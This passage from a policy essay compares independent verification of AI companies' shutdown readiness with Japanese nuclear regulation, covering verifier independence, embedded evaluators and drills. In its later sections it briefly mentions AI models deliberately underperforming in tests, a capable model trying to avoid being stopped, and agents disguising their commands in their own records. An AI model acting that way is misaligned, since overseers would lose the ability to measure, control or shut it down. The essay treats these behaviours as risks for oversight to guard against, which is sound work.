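The dependent verifier's report contains no false statement. Sixty agents kept running, but the company explained that they were test jobs, and the 98.5 per cent that stopped count as "substantially all". The company influenced the report by settling the wording, the date and the list before the drill began.

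On the Sunday, the engineer on call did not know that she could act without an executive's approval, and the executive was on a flight. Another team had opened a separate account for 250 agents to meet a deadline, and nobody had added those agents to the list. The independent verifier found them because it could demand the computing records and knew how to read them. The company needed another 90 minutes to work out how to stop the agents.

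A verifier with the same legal powers but no knowledge of computing clusters would have discovered the 50-minute delay and missed the 250 agents. One with excellent engineers but no power to choose the date would probably have missed the delay. Even a perfect result would only show that the company could handle this fault. The verifier would have to return with a different fault, and the regulator would have to make sure the company had corrected the first.

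### Whether close contact helps

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should work inside the companies. Much of the risk depends on how a developer uses its own models, which outsiders cannot see by testing a public product. Evaluators with employee-like access can follow up on what they notice and question staff. Working on the company's premises can also be more secure than sending sensitive material elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues would start with how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. The first two bear directly on emergency readiness.

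The Hamaoka fraud supports this argument, because an inspector working alongside Chubu's engineers might have heard about it.

Kalkar and colleagues reply that embedding makes it seem normal to evaluate companies on their own terms. They quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff. Evaluators and staff who share training and friends may overlook the same dangers. In Japan, close contact between regulators and utilities mainly helped the utilities.

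The most important thing about a verifier's contact with a company is probably its purpose. NISA used contact with the power companies to find out which rules they would accept, whereas a verifier could use it to get information that an AI company would rather not give. The verifier's staff would work inside the company, with access to records and employees at any hour, but would not discuss pass marks or draft conclusions there. A second team that had never worked at the company would write the verdict. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors permanently stationed at power plants but limits how long each one stays at the same site. Rotating inspectors loses some of what they have learned, which would be serious in a field as small as AI verification.

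Embedded assessments are too new for anyone to know whether this compromise would work for AI. The Japanese evidence shows that a verifier can fail whether it is close to the organization it checks or distant from it.

### Where the comparison with nuclear power fails

Japanese documents directly support the conditions on expert staff, records and deadlines. The arguments about money, appointments and job changes rest mostly on reasoning about incentives and examples from other industries. The claim that these conditions would make tests of AI companies more honest is an inference in every case.

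Nuclear safety had settled standards that an outsider could use to judge Japan, including the IAEA's five layers of defence and the American blackout rule. AI has no comparable standards, and Brundage and colleagues note that there are no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced systems. A verifier that has to invent its own criteria will find it harder to defend them to a company that disputes the result. This is less of a problem for checking readiness than for predicting what a model might do, since a verifier can time a shutdown to check whether it took 15 minutes. A new verifier could begin with claims it can measure this way.

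AI systems also change much faster than reactors. Fukushima Daiichi's equipment stayed in place for decades, but a report on an AI model may be out of date in weeks. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version that the evaluators tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest certificates that lapse automatically when the model, its safeguards or the way people use it changes significantly. Deadlines for fixes can also be short, because an AI company can often correct a missing permission in a day, whereas TEPCO would have needed years to build a seawall.

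Unlike a tsunami, an AI system might behave differently during a drill. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model can deliberately underperform in a test. They want companies to promise not to look at auditors' test material or train models on it without consent. They also suggest that auditors put marked data in the tests to help detect cheating later.

These precautions would not fully solve the problem for shutdown drills. A drill with a harmless planted agent tests the staff and their equipment, but not whether a capable model would try to avoid being stopped. The verifier also cannot rely on the agents' own records, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack disguised their commands. Electricity meters and a computing supplier's bills would be harder for an agent to falsify.

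The largest difference is that private companies, not METI, ran Japan's power reactors, whereas a government may promote AI, use it in its own offices and be responsible for the response when it fails. Officials who depend on an AI system for tax collection or hospital bookings have a reason to avoid finding out what happens without it. A verifier in the same government would have to embarrass its colleagues, and a private one could examine a ministry only if the ministry let it in.

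National audit offices, which examine ministries and report to parliament, are the nearest existing model, though few have the AI expertise they would need. Their independence from ministers would matter most when they tested the ministers themselves. In 2011, the Japanese prime minister was confused about declaring an emergency, and NAIIC found no evidence that anyone used the teleconference link between his office and the agencies involved. An unannounced drill could have revealed both problems, but only if the body running it could require the prime minister to take part.
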